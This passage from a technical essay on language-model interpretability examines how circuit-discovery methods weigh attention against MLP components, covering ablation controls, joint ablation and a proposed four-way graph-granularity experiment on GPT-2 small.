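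The small Goodfire bracket circuit, by contrast, understates attention, although it uses similar units for attention and MLP layers. The researchers found it by looking for a few parts that could produce the right answer with all others removed. The 11 parts they name include none from attention in the model's second layer. Yet removing that layer's attention outputs from the full model, at the token before the closing bracket, lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. A stricter search, described below, gave a graph of 158 parts, more than a third of which belong to attention.

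Neither method is yet a practical way to measure attention's role in a large existing model. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results on linking them to ordinary models, and Goodfire's method has so far covered only a small model.

### Controls that treat both layers alike

Removing a circuit should do more damage than removing a random set of nodes, but the random set must match the circuit in node types as well as size. A random tenth of GPT-2 small's conventional graph contains about 16 nodes, and on average only one of them is an MLP layer. Removing a circuit with ten MLP layers would probably do far more damage than removing such a set, even if the researcher had picked those ten layers at random. Splitting the MLPs into neurons creates the opposite problem, since 100 random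 nodes from a graph of heads and neurons contain less than half a head on average. Li and Subramani avoided this mismatch by using random sets with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers as the circuit. With neurons, one should also draw the random set from the same layers as the circuit, because early and late layers have different functions.

Researchers also need to remove parts together. In Goodfire's model, removing one MLP part lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to more than the joint drop, so the two parts overlap in what they do.

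We can compare attention with MLPs in the same way. Suppose that removing a circuit's heads lowers the logit difference by 3 points, removing its MLP neurons lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3.5. The neurons then contribute 2 points when the heads are present but only 0.5 when the heads are removed. Reporting both numbers is better than dividing the overlap between the heads and neurons to give each a single score.

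Even exact patching can mislead if researchers test one edge at a time. Mueller and colleagues ranked edges by patching each one separately, and this gave the best circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a score of 0.02 (lower is better). But in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the same method scored 0.49, while EAP-IG, which only estimates the effects, scored 0.02. They note that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and that the effects of patching edges separately may not predict what happens when many are missing.

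Goodfire's stricter search takes joint ablation furthest. It looks for the most damaging way to remove parts outside the circuit, in any combination and in whole or in part, and requires the model to keep its answer even then. The six parts in the "her" circuit gave the right word a probability of 0.895 when all other parts were absent, but less than 0.0005 under the most damaging combination. A larger graph of 150 parts still gave 0.443. Evidently, some of the other parts promote different words, and the model needs further parts to suppress them. The test may be too strict, since it can include combinations that never occur in practice, and the researchers say they do not know how much robustness to require.

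The type of ablation can also change the outcome. According to Seth and colleagues, Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Results from Mueller and colleagues show a similar reversal. In GPT-2 small, their IOI search scored 0.03 with activations from another prompt and 0.29 with average activations, where lower is better. One reason for this large gap is that the final test also used activations from another prompt, which favors searches that do the same. In a model they trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the search based on averages recovered the circuit slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better).

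A comparison of attention and MLPs should therefore use at least two types of ablation, such as replacing activations with values from a similar prompt and with averages over many varied prompts. If MLPs matter only when their activations are replaced with averages, they may supply something the task needs in general rather than the information that determines the answer.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

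Even after all these corrections, a circuit made mostly of heads and another made mostly of neurons may describe the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how easily different circuits can do this even when the graph stays the same. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". The task was always the same, but some prompts used common tokens and others used rare ones.

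Circuits for rare tokens were larger than circuits for common tokens and had different edges. Yet edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and the edges that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules.

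They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such differences. Accuracy can be up to 85 points higher when the test keeps every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit instead of only the edges the search selected. Including a whole MLP node likewise keeps all its outgoing edges, along with all its neurons. A circuit with many such nodes can therefore score well even if the search identified little of what the model uses.

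In the study of images and text, too, overlap alone would not have revealed which differences between the circuits mattered. The circuits for the two formats shared few heads and neurons, but Nikankin and colleagues could swap the parts that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between circuits with little loss of faithfulness. Swapping the parts that process the image or the text itself reduced faithfulness to the level obtained with random parts.

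This weakens any direct inference from a circuit's components to its mechanism. But Makou and colleagues used heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, so they could not have detected different neurons at work inside the same layer. To compare a coarse circuit with a fine one, a researcher could remove from the coarse circuit the neurons that the fine search selected. If the coarse circuit then fails, while removing other neurons from the same layers has little effect, both circuits depend on the same computation.

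### A four-cell test

One experiment could separate the effect of node size from other differences between studies. It would compare four graphs of the same model on a single behavior, such as IOI in GPT-2 small.

| | MLP layers whole | MLP layers split into neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers whole | 24 nodes | 36,876 nodes |
| Attention layers split into heads | 156 nodes | 37,008 nodes |

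All four graphs would use the same prompts and the same scores, and would differ only in how they group those scores. The scores would be computed with integrated gradients, using the same path for all nodes. For each graph, the researcher would add nodes in order of absolute score until the circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.8, with all attention and MLP nodes outside it ablated. The researcher would then remove the circuit's attention parts alone, its MLP parts alone, and both together, and compare the damage in each case with that from removing matched random sets.

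If whole-layer nodes cause searches to omit MLPs, a search of the 156-node graph should omit at least one MLP layer that a search with split MLPs includes. Removing the neurons selected from that layer should also do more damage than removing random neurons from it. If the 156-node circuit contains every MLP layer, the claim fails for IOI. Merging each layer's attention heads into one node can test whether cancellation is a serious problem. Layer 10 contains strong heads with opposite effects, so if cancellation is serious, that attention layer should rank lower after merging.

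The claim that heads get credit for the work of MLPs is about the routes between nodes, so testing it requires the extra path patching already suggested for the S-inhibition heads, with the MLPs held fixed. If the claim is right, the effect should be much smaller than when the MLPs recompute. Splitting the MLPs should not change the size of this difference, but it would let the researcher find the neurons responsible.

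If the problem is how the circuit is described, the same MLP layers should appear whether or not the researcher splits them into neurons, but a small fraction of those neurons should be enough. Repeating the test on the greater-than task should then select many of the same layers but different neurons. The claim would be wrong for IOI if the model needed most of the neurons in each layer, because treating the layer as one node would not obscure a smaller mechanism.

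The grid can also show whether the uneven split is the cause. If it is, attention should account for a larger share of the circuit's effect in the 156-node circuit than in either the 24-node or the 37,008-node circuit. Since a head is still much larger than a neuron, a further run should split the heads into channels and check whether the result holds.

Existing studies fill every cell of the table except the one that combines whole attention layers with single neurons, but they use different models and tasks. Most circuit research, including Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, splits attention into heads but keeps MLP layers whole. Stolfo and colleagues kept both kinds of layer whole when studying arithmetic. Yao and colleagues combined heads with neurons for verb agreement, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues did for images and text. Haider and colleagues' search could remove units of every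 size at once, so it does not isolate the effect of any one way of dividing the model. Li and Subramani came closest to a controlled comparison by using the same prompts and scores for whole MLP layers and for neurons. Their neuron graph left out attention, and adding the heads to it would complete the bottom row.
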